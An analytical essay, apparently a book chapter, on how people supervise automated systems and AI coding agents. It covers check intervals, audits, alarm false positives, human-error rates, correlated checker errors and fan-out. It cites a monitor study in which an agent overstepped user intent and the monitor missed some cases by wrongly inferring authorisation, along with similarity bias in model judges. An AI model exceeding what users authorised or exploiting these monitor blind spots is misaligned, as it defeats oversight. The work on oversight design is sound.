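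Accident investigators use the word "complacency" very freely. According to Aerossurance, an aviation safety consultancy, Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch classified "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75% of the accidents and incidents involving track workers that it examined back to 2005. In a near miss at Bessacarr in 2015, a team walked back from its work site along a line open to trains. Everyone on the team agreed that complacency was a factor. But they had walked back the same way earlier without trouble and assumed they could do it again, which explains the decision well enough without the label. Gemma Innes-Jones, whose work Aerossurance discusses, suggests asking whether people saw the risk and, if so, how much of it they were willing to accept.

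Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, defended the concept of complacency by tying it to attention. They reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. That claim is falsifiable, so it partly answers Dekker and Hollnagel. Parasuraman and Manzey also defined complacency partly as monitoring below some standard, which concedes much to Moray and Inagaki. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, similarly describe it as "sub-optimal monitoring".

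Few experiments establish how often a supervisor should check an automated task. People with competing tasks check it less, and they should, because each look takes attention away from the other tasks. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to set a standard for a flight simulation with one automated task. They calculated the best way to divide attention and applied the result to data from earlier experiments. People whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored it less efficiently than they could have, but they became more efficient over time.

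Bagheri and Jamieson considered this improvement inconsistent with complacency. It doesn't fit the usual account, in which a steady machine gradually leads people to check less than they should. Yet the participants' monitoring was still suboptimal, so they could count as complacent under the later definition. The disagreement is partly about whether "complacency" means a level of checking or a decline in it.

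### Models of how people sample instruments

Engineers began studying how often people should look at an instrument in the 1960s. John Senders started from the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem from signal processing. Under this theorem, an observer needs at least 2*W* samples a second to reconstruct a signal whose fastest component repeats *W* times a second. A pointer that swings back and forth at most once every two seconds therefore needs at least one glance a second, and a slower pointer needs fewer.

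Senders had five students watch four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and press a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. *Visual sampling processes revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) reports that the students' glances per second followed 0.05 + 2.44*W*, close to the theory. Later experiments with six dials, including two very slow ones, gave 0.18 + 0.61*W*. By that equation, people looked at the slowest dial about three times as often as the theorem requires and at the fastest half as often.

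Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial task with 86 students and a modern eye tracker, and found glance rates that closely matched those of Senders. Unlike Senders, they could also see what each dial was showing when someone looked at it. People were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was near the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away, and they also looked more at fast-moving pointers, so they were not checking at fixed intervals.

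The students responded to only about half of the crossings within half a second. They did worst on the slowest dial, catching 31% of its crossings compared with at least 47% on each of the others. Yet they looked at that dial more often than the theorem requires. This supports Moray and Inagaki, because a missed signal is then poor evidence that someone looked too rarely.

A supervisor of a coding agent can copy these students only if something visible changes before the failure causes harm. Repeated retries of the same command are one such change, like a pointer nearing its threshold. A silent failure gives no warning, so the display can't help the supervisor decide when to check.

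Senders's theory also leaves out how much harm a missed signal does, which a model by Carbonell added. In Carbonell's model, each look at one instrument postpones a look at the others. The risk of leaving an instrument unchecked is the harm that would result if it passed a limit, multiplied by the probability that it will, which grows with the time since the last look. Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, worked out how long a supervisor should wait between looks to get the best overall result, assuming that the supervisor resets the controls after each look. His method estimates before each look how much the new information is likely to be worth.

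Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, tested people on a task of this kind and found that they tended to check too often when long intervals between checks were best. But the participants were predicting a signal that fluctuated all the time. Someone who has seen the same good result a hundred times in a row may well become complacent and check too rarely.

### The best interval when harm builds up

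For some failures, a supervisor can calculate the best interval between checks with simple mathematics. For example, if an agent that updates an online shop's prices starts entering wrong ones, the shop loses money every hour until someone notices. Let *C* be the cost of one check, λ the number of failures per hour of running, *h* the harm per hour that a failure goes unnoticed, and *T* the number of hours between checks.

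Checking every *T* hours costs *C*/*T* per hour. A failure is equally likely to begin at any point between two checks, so on average it lasts *T*/2 hours before the next check and does *hT*/2 of harm. Failures begin at a rate of λ per hour, so

*cost per hour = C/T + λhT/2*

Longer intervals make the first term smaller and the second larger. Setting the derivative, −*C*/*T*² + λ*h*/2, to zero gives the interval with the lowest total:

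*T\* = √(2C/(λh))*

At this interval the supervisor spends exactly as much on checking as the shop loses to failures, and the total is √(2*C*λ*h*) per hour.

The table applies the formula to three illustrative agents, assuming each check costs $10. The first fails once in 500 hours and does $200 of harm for each hour the failure goes unnoticed. The second is 100 times as reliable. The third is as reliable as the second, but its owner uses it for work where an unnoticed failure does 100 times as much harm.

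| Agent | Best interval | Average harm per failure | Total cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 500 hours, $200 an hour | 7 hours | $707 | $2.83 |
| 1 failure in 50,000 hours, $200 an hour | 71 hours | $7,071 | $0.28 |
| 1 failure in 50,000 hours, $20,000 an hour | 7 hours | $70,711 | $2.83 |

With the second agent, failures go unnoticed for ten times as long, but the total cost falls to a tenth. After one of its rare failures, an investigator would find that wrong prices had been losing the shop money for a day and a half on average, and sometimes for almost three days. The supervisor would look negligent despite having followed the best possible schedule, which illustrates Moray and Inagaki's objection.

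The same formula can also show that a supervisor is at fault. Someone who checks the third agent every 71 hours because it almost never fails is considering its reliability but ignoring the stakes. They are checking ten times too rarely, and total costs would be about $14 an hour instead of $2.83.

Checking twice as often as the formula recommends, or half as often, raises the total cost by only 25%. A supervisor therefore needs only rough estimates of the formula's three inputs, and can fit the checks around meals and meetings without losing much.

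The square root comes from this particular pattern of costs. In the flight simulation that Bagheri and Jamieson modelled, the best strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was.

### When the formula gives the wrong answer

Some harm is immediate and irreversible. If each failure immediately does a fixed amount of damage *F*, failures add an average of λ*F* damage per hour whatever the checking interval *T*, so no checking schedule can reduce it. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. Nobody would check often enough to catch that, so the supervisor has to prevent such actions in advance by limiting the agent's permissions or requiring approval. Driving leaves a little more time, but however rare hazards are, the interval between checks still has to be shorter than the few seconds between a hazard appearing and a crash.

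Harm can also build up faster the longer a failure lasts, as when other developers build on faulty code. If the harm grows with the square of the time unnoticed, reaching *gt*² after *t* hours, the average harm per failure is *gT*²/3 and the best interval is the cube root of 3*C*/(2λ*g*). Making the agent 100 times as reliable then lengthens the best interval by a factor of only 4.6, compared with ten when harm builds up steadily.

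The failure rate is usually the least certain input. By the rule of three, an agent that has run for 1,500 hours without a failure could still fail as often as once in 500 hours. At $200 an hour, that rate justifies a check every 7 hours. The agent would need 150,000 failure-free hours, or about 17 years of continuous running, for its record alone to support the 71-hour interval.

Underestimating the failure rate also costs more than overestimating it. If a supervisor believes the agent fails once in 50,000 hours and checks every 71 hours, but it actually fails once in 500, the schedule costs about $11.45 an hour more than the best one. Checking every 7 hours when the agent actually fails once in 50,000 costs about $1.15 an hour more than the best schedule. A supervisor who can't tell which agent they have should lean towards the shorter interval.

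If the failure rate changes, the interval between checks should change too. Factory inspectors can do this by using the result of the latest sample to decide how long to wait before the next. *An economic evaluation of variable sampling interval Shewhart control charts for means* (1987) models the costs of such a scheme. A supervisor could similarly return to short intervals after a doubtful result or a new version of the underlying model, and lengthen them as good results accumulate. This works only if the checks can detect the change. If they miss a new kind of failure, their clean results would lengthen the interval when it should be getting shorter.

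The basic formula assumes that every check finds any failure present. If each check instead finds a failure with probability *q*, independently of earlier checks, a failure lasts *T*(1/*q* − 1/2) hours on average. When *q* is 40%, the average is 2*T*, compared with *T*/2 when checks never miss. For the first agent in the table, this reduces the best interval from 7 hours to 3.5 and doubles the total cost to $5.66 an hour.

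Repeating a check often doesn't give a supervisor a new chance to catch a fault. A supervisor who reads the same summary each time will keep missing a fault that the summary leaves out, however often they read it. In that case, a different kind of check helps much more than checking more often.

Treating *q* as a constant is also a problem because people miss more of what they rarely see. At the best intervals in the table, there would be a failure to catch in 1.4% of checks on the first agent, but in only 0.14% of checks on the second, so the supervisor of the second, more reliable agent will probably have a lower *q*. Correcting for this would mean checking more often, which makes failures rarer still at each check. Automating part of the check would avoid this problem, provided the program can recognise the fault.

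### Random audits

Many agents produce separate pieces of work, such as code changes or replies to customers, and a supervisor must decide how many to review. If correcting faults is the only benefit, reviewing an item saves money on average when *pqH* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the share of items that are faulty, *q* is the share of faults the reviewer catches, *H* is the cost of a fault that gets through and *C* is the cost of a review. In an illustrative case with a $10 review, a $500 fault and a reviewer who catches 40% of faults, reviewing everything saves money only if more than 5% of items are faulty.

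But the supervisor has to know which side of 5% the agent is on, and that is a good reason to review a random sample. By the calculation behind the rule of three, the number of items needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one fault is

*n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − pq)*

which is roughly 3/(*pq*).

| Share of items that are faulty | Reviews needed if reviewers catch every fault | Reviews needed if they catch 40% |
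|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 149 |
| 1% | 299 | 748 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7,488 |

At ten minutes per review, 299 items would take about 50 hours and 748 items about 125 hours. A team that reviews ten items a week would need almost a year and a half to reach 748, even though that pace might feel conscientious.

The 40% figure is close to what Dissanayake and colleagues found, and may be too high for reviewers who find something in only one item in 250. The formula also assumes that reviewers have some chance of finding each kind of fault.

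Finding one fault in a sample gives little information about how many there are in total. If perfect reviewers find one fault in 299 items, that result is compatible with a true fault rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 1.9%. Auditing a sample also leaves most of the faults in place. If 100 of 10,000 items are faulty, a perfect review of 299 random ones will remove about three faults and leave about 97.

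A supervisor can get much more from the same effort by auditing different kinds of work separately. Take the earlier invented example, in which 5% of an agent's tasks were database migrations and 10% of those failed. If all its other work were correct, a perfect reviewer would need 598 randomly chosen tasks for a 95% chance of finding a fault. If the reviewer sampled only migrations, 29 would be enough. But the supervisor has to suspect migrations first, so it makes sense to keep some reviews for tasks chosen at random.

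Checking only suspicious-looking items would probably find more faults per hour, but the supervisor could not use the results to estimate the overall fault rate. It would also miss faults in items that look fine, which are the faults most likely to reach customers.

Audits can also work by deterrence. *A Note on Strategic Sampling in Agencies* analyses how large a sample should be when its main purpose is to influence the people whose work is sampled. Deterrence requires someone who expects the audit and changes their behaviour because of it, so a supervisor should not assume that it will work on a software agent. It could work on human supervisors. If Uber's managers had regularly reviewed a random sample of recordings from its test cars, operators would have had reason to expect that someone would notice them using a phone.

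## What alarms and second checkers add

Unlike a person who checks at intervals, a program can examine every action before it takes effect and flag the ones that look wrong. The person then judges the flagged actions instead of searching for failures. This makes vigilance much less important, but the person sees only what the program flags.

Far fewer failures can get through when a program acts as a second checker than when it acts only as an alarm, but the person has to review more items. Suppose a program flags 90% of failures and a person recognises 90% of the failures they look at. With an alarm, the person sees only the flagged items and only the person can stop a failure. Both have to succeed, so 19% of failures get through. With a second checker, the person also reviews everything the program passes, and either can stop a failure. A failure then gets through only when both miss it,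 which happens 1% of the time if their misses are independent.

### Why most flags are false

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports error rates for the automated check that later became the default in Claude Code. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without being checked, because reading changes nothing and version control records the edits. A language model checks most other actions, such as shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. It first applies a quick yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking, then reasons step by step about whatever the filter flagged.

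Anthropic ran the check on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted. The check blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and let through 17% of the overstepping ones. If *p* is the share of actions that are failures, *d* the share of failures flagged and *f* the share of ordinary actions flagged, then

*share of flags that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)*

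The table applies Anthropic's rates (*d* = 0.83, *f* = 0.004) to a million actions at three illustrative failure rates.

| Failure rate | Real failures flagged | Ordinary actions flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8,300 | 3,960 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 3,996 | 17%, or about one in six |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 4,000 | 2%, or about one in fifty |

The number of false flags hardly changes from row to row, because nearly all actions are ordinary in each. A more reliable agent therefore makes each flag less likely to be real, even though the check is as good as before. If the agent fails once in 10,000 actions, the check can wrongly block only about one ordinary action in 12,000 for half its flags to be real. It now wrongly blocks one in 250.

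Car designers faced this problem long before software developers did. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, showed that because collisions are so rare, most warnings can be false even when the system is sensitive and has a low false-alarm rate. Tuning the system doesn't easily solve this. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, describes a trade-off in which earlier warnings give the driver more time to react but are more often unnecessary.

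Anthropic's two-stage check makes such a trade. The first filter alone misses only 6.6% of the overstepping actions but blocks 8.5% of the ordinary ones. If 1 action in 1,000 were a failure, about 1 in 92 of its flags would be correct. At that rate, the second stage would remove about 81,000 false flags per million actions but let through 104 more failures. Most people would accept that trade for ordinary coding, though perhaps not for a production database.

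The 17% is the least certain of these figures. The check missed nine of 52 actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any overstepping that nobody noticed. The check judges whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it, but not whether the work is correct, so a migration that the user requested could pass and still lose a few hundred customer records.

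Anthropic keeps most false alarms from reaching the user by sending each block back to the agent with the reason, and calling the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. If no user is connected, the run ends. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would need about 5,000 ordinary actions to accumulate 20 false blocks, so a call to the user is much better evidence of trouble than a single block. The evidence is weaker than this calculation suggests, because false blocks cluster when a legitimate job repeatedly needs something that the check treats as dangerous.

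### What false alarms and misses do to people

Researchers distinguish two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means acting when it sounds, and reliance means attending to other things while it is silent. In principle, false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance.

In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley gave 32 students a tracking task and an automated aid that monitored a system for them. Aids that missed failures seemed to reduce only reliance, so the students watched the system more closely. Aids that gave false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance, which is the readiness to respond to an alarm, and they hurt overall performance more than aids that missed failures. This is a problem for designers, who usually prefer false alarms to misses because false alarms look harmless.

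People also tend to respond to roughly the share of alarms they expect to be true. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about 90% of participants did this in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*. If developers did the same when one in six flags was real, and could not tell real flags from false ones, they would act on 17% of flags. A check that flags 83% of failures would then lead them to stop only 14% of failures. Developers who read the flagged command should do better, since it gives them more information than a buzzer would.

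Matching is a poor strategy. Suppose judging a flag takes $1 of a developer's time and missing a failure costs $500. Even if only one flag in fifty is real, reading each one saves about $10 on average for that $1, provided the developer recognises the real ones. Ignoring the flags is therefore an expensive mistake, though a natural one when 98% of them are false.

In *Alarm mistrust in automobiles* (Bliss and Acton, 2003), 70 people drove a simulator with collision alarms that were right 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. Drivers swerved more appropriately when the alarms were more reliable, but they still had to avoid the collision themselves, and some crashed even when the alarms were always right.

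False alarms can teach people to ignore true ones, but this "cry wolf" effect does not always occur. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites work by Sorkin and Woods in which a person with an automated aid outperformed a person alone only when the aid's false-alarm rate was fairly low. But Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, examined 495 real-world alerts about possible mid-air conflicts, about 45% of them false, and found little sign of the effect. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded more slowly. They had often begun to redirect the aircraft before the alert sounded.

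Those air traffic controllers were already watching the traffic, so they could see whether an alert made sense. A developer who returns from other work to find a flag lacks that context. The air traffic result is therefore encouraging mainly for supervisors who stay involved and so need alarms least.

The effect of a false alarm also depends on whether the user can understand why it sounded. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, compared random alarms, which drivers could not interpret, with unnecessary alarms, which sounded in situations that the system classified as hazardous but the driver did not. Random alarms reduced trust and compliance, while unnecessary but understandable ones increased both in later events. If this carries over to agents, a flag that names the branch about to be deleted would do little harm when the user did want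 it deleted, but an unexplained warning would lead the user to click past the next one. The formula above counts both as false alarms, so it does not capture this difference.

### How much credit an operator gets

Engineers who design chemical plants estimate how often accidents will happen by multiplying how often something goes wrong by each safeguard's probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it does not work when needed. For a person responding to an alarm, the usual figure is 0.1, which normally covers the sensor and the alarm as well as the person's response.

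Suppose a tank would overfill once in ten years without safeguards. An operator with a failure probability of 0.1 would reduce that to once in 100 years, and adding an automatic cut-off with a failure probability of 0.01 would reduce it to once in 10,000 years.

The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001) gives this credit only for simple, well-documented actions that follow a clear and reliable signal. The operator must also have enough time, know what to do and be able to do it, and the alarm must not depend on the equipment whose failure caused the problem. Many alerts from software agents would not meet several of these conditions, because they arrive without written instructions for responding and the supervisor has to work out what happened before knowing what to do.

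The last condition failed at the Buncefield fuel depot in England on 11 December 2005, when a petrol tank overflowed and the resulting explosion injured more than 40 people. According to the British regulators' report, *Buncefield: Why did it happen?* (2011), the tank's level gauge had stuck. The operators' alarms relied on the same gauge, so none sounded. A separate switch should have stopped the filling, but nobody had fitted the padlock that held it in its working position. The stuck gauge was a common cause, a single fault that disabled both the display and the alarms. An operator assumed to catch nine overfills in ten would have caught none that began this way.

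Error rates below 1 in 10 are possible for easier work. The consultancy Process Improvement Institute puts the lower limit at 1 error in 100 for routine plant tasks that people do between once a month and once a year, and at 1 in 1,000 for those they do several times a day. Both figures assume excellent working conditions. By its estimates, high stress doubles the error rate and a highly complex task multiplies it by 5, which together raise 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. Poor training multiplies the rate by another 10, so the operator would err every time and provide no protection.

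### THERP and its numbers

The nuclear industry has a more detailed method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set it out in their *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983), which gives analysts estimated error probabilities for use in assessing a plant's risks. A 1980 draft from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists these for people who check others' work:

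| Kind of check | Chance of missing an error | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Routine check with a written procedure | 10% | 5% to 50% |
| Routine check without one | 20% | 10% to 90% |
| Special one-off check, such as watching a novice | 5% | 1% to 10% |
| Hands-on check with special measurements | 1% | 0.5% to 5% |

The best checker in the table takes new measurements instead of looking over the first person's work. For valve operations, the draft gives no credit to a checker who only reads the paperwork. It also estimates a 90% chance that a supervisor believes an instruction was carried out when it was not. Someone who accepts an agent's summary as a record of what it did is in much the same position.

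The draft estimates that operators are more likely to miss an alarm when others are sounding. It puts the chance of failing to respond to a lone alarm at 1 in 10,000. With ten alarms sounding, the chance of missing any particular one is 5%, and with more than 40 it is 25%. The draft also estimates that an operator who has silenced an alarm and is then distracted for more than a minute has a 95% chance of not going back to it.

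One case in the draft shows how much a person's other duties matter. At one nuclear plant, an operator had to start the backup water supply by hand whenever the reactor shut down. More than 40 alarms might be sounding, which by these figures would suggest a 25% chance of failure. The analysts chose 5% for the regular operator because they judged that at least a tenth of those alarms would point to the same event. The plant had also assigned a second operator, who had no other duties and a standing instruction to start the supply after any shutdown. The analysts estimated this person's chance of failure at 0.2%, about 25 times lower.

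A 1983 companion guide from the NRC estimates an initial 8.2% chance that the control-room crew fails in another emergency. The estimate falls to 7.3% when it includes an alarm that would remind the operators of one step if they forgot it. Replacing a chart recorder with a digital meter and redrawing a graph to make it easier to read reduces it to 4.2%. The alarm made less difference because it covered only one step, and most of the risk came from misreading the instruments.

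### How far to trust such numbers

THERP's figures look more precise than they are. The draft acknowledges that its estimates for maintenance workers' use of written procedures rest on the analysts' experience, with no objective data. Its ranges are wide enough to change a decision, since a routine checker is a serious safeguard at a 5% miss rate but not at 50%. Swain and his colleagues replied that a risk analysis mainly needs the right order of magnitude, and that listing every possible error is useful even if the probabilities are rough.

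Estimates of human error rates have some empirical support. Barry Kirwan (1997) had 30 British practitioners use THERP and two other methods to estimate error rates that were already known. About 72% of their estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to tell a weak safeguard from a strong one, but not to choose reliably between two similar ones.

Human reliability analysis methods can also disagree with each other. Forester, Kolaczkowski and colleagues, in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) in the Context of HRA Validation/Benchmarking*, describe an international effort to compare the methods' predictions with the performance of real nuclear crews. Large differences in the methods' scope and underlying models prompted the effort. A later American study found that teams applying the same method to the same events could reach noticeably different answers.

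For supervisors of agents, the larger problem is that these figures come from other kinds of work. A valve is either open or closed, and the checker has a list of which it should be, whereas a code reviewer often has to work out what correct code would look like. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment missed 61% of silent defects, and 86% of testers in Anthropic's test of permission prompts approved a dangerous command. Both rates exceed the upper end of THERP's range for a routine check with a written procedure. An organisation that applied the 10% figure to its code reviewers would probably greatly overestimate how many defects they catch.

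THERP also uses a fixed miss rate for the checker, although people miss a larger share of the things they rarely see. Analysts can account for this effect only by measuring it, for example by planting known faults among the items under review.

### When checkers miss the same things

If one checker misses 10% of errors, adding a second of equal ability might seem to reduce the misses to 1%. That is true only if the second checker is no more likely than usual to miss an error that the first has missed. THERP allows for shared misses with five levels of dependence. For a second checker who would miss a share *k* of errors when working independently, the chance of missing one that the first has already missed is

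*k + a(1 − k)*

where *a* is 0 for zero dependence, 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate, 1/2 for high and 1 for complete. The table shows the result when each checker alone misses 10%.

| Dependence | Second checker also misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10% | 1% |
| Low | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | 23% | 2.3% |
| High | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 100% | 10% |

The NRC draft tells analysts to assume high dependence when several people check the same routine work, and to give credit for no more than two of them. Under high dependence, the second checker roughly halves the errors that get through, whereas an independent one would cut them by 90%.

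Correcting for dependence between operators can change a safety analysis considerably. The Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear risk, considered three operators who each had a 10% chance of failing to act within two minutes of an alarm. It treated them as independent and put the chance that all three would fail at 1 in 1,000. The THERP draft repeated the calculation with dependence and got about 1 in 100.

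Analysts choose the level of dependence by judging how the people work together. In the 1983 guide's emergency example, one operator works the controls while a second directs a junior colleague by telephone. The guide expects the second operator to mostly trust the first to get things right, so it assumes high dependence, with the second catching about half of the first's errors. A similar assumption probably suits two developers who approve the same code change, especially if the second can see that the first has approved it.

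Nobody has shown that the values of *a* are right. Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the handbook documented no basis for these values and recommended revising them, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. They estimated dependence from student operators' errors on a simplified reactor simulator and found that it ranged from 20% to 100% across eight pairs of actions.

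These estimates are uncertain because each pair of actions had only 12 to 16 usable trials, and both actions failed in only one or two of them. One of the 100% estimates therefore rests on a single trial. The data also come from successive actions in the same run, and two people checking each other may behave differently. Still, the estimates vary enough that a single fixed value for every situation is hard to defend. In newer guidance, the NRC asks analysts to identify the factors that make a second error more likely after a first.

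*Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) tested the effect of a second person more directly, by comparing two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Crews were just as likely as individuals to miss events that the aid failed to mention and to follow its wrong advice. In the earlier experiment, students working alone missed 41% of the events the aid failed to mention. If two people each missed 41% independently, both would miss the same event only 17% of the time, so the second person should have made an obvious difference.

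Perhaps each crew member left the checking to the other, or both left it to the aid. Participants who were told about automation bias followed wrong advice less often but were no better at noticing what the aid had missed. A later study by Mosier and colleagues found that automation bias persisted in crews of professional pilots too.

### Independent programs and language models

Separate programs also share mistakes, even when their authors never meet. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million test inputs. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 130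 expected if their failures had been independent.

Some programmers had made similar mistakes, while others had made different ones that caused failures on the same difficult inputs. So working separately is not enough to make errors independent when parts of the problem are hard. A second version still helped. By the published counts, an average version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and an average pair failed together on about 13. If failures had been independent, the average pair would have failed together on fewer than one. That difference matters a great deal for an aircraft and much less for an online shop.

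Language models seem to share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but so did the larger and more accurate models, even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion and also found that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves.

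The 60% figure means that comparing two models' answers would fail to reveal most of the errors they both make on such questions. It is not a miss rate for all errors. Both studies tested models that are now well behind the best, mostly on questions with short answers, so the exact number may not apply to agents. But since errors became more alike as models improved, there is little reason to think the problem has gone away.

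Anthropic's check has the same risk, because one Claude model judges the actions of another. The designers reduced the dependence by giving the check only the user's messages and the agent's actions, without the agent's explanations. When they tried adding the agent's messages and the results of its actions, the check got worse at catching overstepping. A reviewer who reads the agent's account of a change before looking at the change may also become worse at catching problems.

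The agent and the check still share one source of error, the user's instruction. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The agent had presumably interpreted the instruction just as generously. When a request is ambiguous, the two models' errors can't be independent, and a clearer request would help both.

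People and the check also tend to catch the same commands. In the test with 1,053 testers, people stopped 15% of the dangerous commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. This is slightly above high dependence on THERP's scale, but the estimate is based on only six commands that people caught and the check missed.

Independence can therefore matter more than accuracy in a second check. If the first checker misses 10% of errors, a second who is equally accurate but highly dependent on the first leaves 5.5% of errors undetected. A cruder check that misses 30% of errors, but does so independently of the first checker, leaves only 3%. In the database migration, a second developer reading the same script and the same passing tests might well overlook the lost customers. Comparing record counts before and after the migration would catch that loss, though it would miss most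 other faults.

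## How many agents one person can supervise

Every safeguard that requires a person to act takes up some of that person's time. A supervisor can properly investigate every flag from one agent, but may have to choose which flags to investigate when supervising fifty. Engineers use the term fan-out for the number of agents one person can supervise at once without performance falling.

### Neglect time and interaction time

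Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, proposed a way to estimate fan-out in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), and later developed it with their colleague Jacob Crandall. The estimate needs two measurements. Neglect time (NT) is how long an agent performs acceptably unattended, and interaction time (IT) is how long one intervention takes. While one agent runs unattended, the supervisor has time to help NT/IT others, so

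*fan-out = NT/IT + 1*

An illustrative agent that runs for 40 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help gives a fan-out of 40/2 + 1 = 21.

This is a ceiling, because it assumes that the agents need help one after another and that the supervisor always knows at once what to do. Missy Cummings and Paul Mitchell corrected for this in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008) by adding the time an agent spends waiting (WT):

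*fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1*

An agent may wait because the supervisor is still working out its situation, is busy with another agent, or has not noticed that it needs help. With 3 minutes of waiting per intervention, the fan-out in the example drops from 21 to 40/5 + 1 = 9.

The correction counts all waiting as time taken from the supervisor. Working out what an agent is doing does take the supervisor's time, but an agent waiting in a queue does not, so for queues the formula is better understood as a penalty for leaving agents idle.

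Queueing theory gives a more direct estimate of that idle time. Suppose the 21 agents need help at random moments, and their running times and interventions vary widely around averages of 40 and 2 minutes, following the exponential distributions usually assumed. The supervisor is then busy 87% of the time, and an agent that needs help waits more than 6 minutes for it on average. With nine agents, the average wait is about a minute.

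Both fan-out formulas also assume that somebody knows when the neglect time has run out. The supervisor knows this when an agent stops and asks for help, but not when it fails silently. The price-updating agent in the earlier example failed once in 500 hours, and the best interval between checks was 7 hours. If a check or a repair takes ten minutes, a person who did nothing else could cover only about 42 such agents. The basic formula gives a fan-out of 3,001 because it leaves out the time spent looking for failures, and an organisation whose agents seem reliable may be tempted to use that figure.

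### Experiments with missiles and drones

Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested the limit on 42 US Navy personnel in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007). Each participant supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight, redirecting them to urgent new targets while handling other tasks. With 16 missiles, participants performed significantly worse on three separate measures and were less aware of the situation.

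The results also suggested that performance declines once a person is busy more than about 70% of the time. A supervisor at the full fan-out of 21 would be busy all the time. Staying below 70% would limit that supervisor to 14 agents, even without allowing for waiting.

Cummings and Mitchell applied their correction to a simulation in which one operator supervised several drones. Counting the waiting time cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and the largest part of the waiting came from operators who had lost track of the situation. Better automation helped, but waiting still reduced capacity by 36% when the system handled most of the work and operators stepped in only for exceptions.

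One person can direct far more machines when the machines work as a group. *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Julie Adams, Joshua Hamell and Phillip Walker, 2023) describes a field exercise at a US Army training site. A commander completed missions with a swarm of that size, although the commander's estimated workload often exceeded the overload threshold. Because the robots shared missions, one instruction could start many of them. Fan-out is a more useful concept for agents with separate jobs, such as robotaxis with different passengers.

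### A shared pool of operators

At robotaxi companies, any free operator answers the next request, as in a call centre, instead of looking after particular cars. The number of cars per operator then depends on how often requests arrive and how long each one takes.

In an illustrative fleet of 3,000 vehicles, each vehicle requests help once an hour, and each request takes a minute to handle. That makes 50 requests a minute, enough to keep 50 operators busy on average. If 70 operators share all the requests, they are busy 71% of the time, and only about one request in 200 has to wait. If each operator instead supervised a fixed group of 43 vehicles, the workload would be the same, but a vehicle would wait nearly two minutes on average because it could not use a free operator from another group. The drawback of sharing operators across the fleet is that every request reaches someone who knows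 nothing about what the vehicle has been doing.

Pooling works well only while total demand stays below capacity. If requests double to 100 a minute, 70 operators can answer 70 of them, and the queue initially grows by 30 a minute. The growth slows as more vehicles wait, since a waiting vehicle makes no new requests. The queue would level off at about 830 vehicles, each waiting around 12 minutes for a minute of help. A 40% increase in requests would use up all the spare capacity, so staffing that looks generous on an ordinary day leaves a fairly small margin.

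### Waymo's remote assistance

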